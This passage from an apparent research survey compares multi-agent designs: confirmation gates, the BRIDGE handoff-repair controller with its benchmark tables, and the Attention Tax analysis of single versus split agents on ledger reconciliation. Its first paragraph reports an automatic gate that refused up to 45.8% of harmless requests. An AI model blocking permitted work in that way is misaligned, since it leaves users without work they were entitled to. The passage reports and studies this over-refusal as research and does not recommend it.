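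They didn't test this, but they did test an automatic gate on recorded runs. It refused to sign a list if, for example, the request contained a word such as "must" or "never" that no entry covered. It refused 45.8% of harmless requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b. If every refusal became a question, users might soon confirm without reading, so it seems sensible to ask only about actions that would be hard to reverse. When *MasDrift* checked tool calls against the original request, few calls needed confirmation.

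The question also has to make the difference between the readings clear. A manager who expects to see the list first could still say yes to "Shall I pay the approved invoices on Friday?" It is much harder to misunderstand "All fourteen invoices match their orders, but you haven't approved the payments. Should I send them now?"

### Repairing a faulty handoff

Sometimes another agent already has the missing information. *BRIDGE* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller that checks handoffs for required facts that are missing, went to the wrong agent, or arrived but weren't used. The controller can request a fact from the sender or, if the fact is already available, add it to the message.

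To find out which repairs are worthwhile, the researchers built 200 test runs, most with a deliberate fault, and compared how the runs ended with and without a repair. BRIDGE makes a repair only if it helped often enough in these runs. If the repair doesn't deliver the missing fact, BRIDGE sends the original message instead. The table shows the share of tasks that teams completed on the benchmarks SILO-BENCH, which tests how agents combine scattered information, and TeamBench, which tests teams with separate roles.

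| Benchmark and model | No repair | Agents ask each other when unsure | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SILO-BENCH, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63.3% | 61.1% | 75.6% |
| SILO-BENCH, GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.9% | 65.6% | 77.8% |
| TeamBench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 48.9% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| TeamBench, GPT-5.6 Terra | 46.7% | 48.9% | 52.2% |

On SILO-BENCH with DeepSeek, repairing every apparent gap lowered success from 63.3% with no repairs to 56.7%, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.063). Of the repairs that BRIDGE decided against, 87.5% would have changed nothing, because agents often manage without a missing detail. Asking the sender helped in 15% of the trials with DeepSeek and 25% with GPT-5.6 Terra and never did harm, but under the researchers' scoring formula the benefit was too small to justify asking.

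BRIDGE works only if the facts each agent needs are specified beforehand. It could detect a handoff that doesn't mention approval, but it might well let through one that mentions the wrong approval.

### When one agent is the better choice

A single agent has no handoffs to repair, but its context grows as it works. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models this trade-off. Each step becomes riskier as the context gets longer. A fresh agent avoids that added risk, but the handoff to it may lose information. The paper's model implies that splitting a sequence of steps among agents would never help if an agent's accuracy didn't depend on the length of its context.

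They illustrate this with an agent that reconciles a ledger. Suppose each transaction already in the context adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of error at the next one, and each handoff costs about 2% of the chance of success. Handing off after every transaction would pay only for ledgers of at least 22 transactions. It would be better to give each agent several. If h is the cost of a handoff and a is the risk added per step, the best number of steps per agent in a long task is about

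√(2h/a) = √(2 × 0.02 / 0.002) ≈ 4.5.

They then ran a real version with gpt-oss-20b and 100 ledgers of each length. In the split version, a fresh agent took over after every five transactions, with a note of about 300 tokens from the previous agent.

| Transactions | Correct final balance, single agent | Correct final balance, split |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

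The single agent's error rate per transaction rose from 2.7% when its context was under 2,000 tokens to 71% when it was over 36,000. Anchan and Sen used this rise and a separate measurement of the loss from handoffs to predict that splitting the work among several agents would be better from about ten transactions, but they didn't test ledgers that short. The handoffs were also unusually good because the instructions specified what each note had to contain, such as the balance and any amounts on hold, whereas in many tasks nobody knows in advance which details will matter.

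Long contexts can also make a model less likely to follow instructions. In a pilot study, the same model did arithmetic about as well after 63,000 tokens of unrelated text as without any, but the share of answers missing a required final line rose from 0% to 25.5%. Nearly all of those answers still had the right number, so a single agent can drift from its instructions while doing the work correctly. Repeating the instruction next to each question might help, though the study didn't test this.

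One agent is probably better when the whole task fits within the context length the model handles reliably, or when later steps depend on details that are hard to list in advance. Splitting the task is better when the parts are largely separate and a short note can hold everything the next agent needs. Anchan and Sen cite a study in which an expert's division of a task with long price tables raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, while frameworks that designed the team automatically gained at most 6.6 points. The vendor payments probably didn't need a team, since one agent could easily have kept fourteen invoices and the manager's two sentences in its context.
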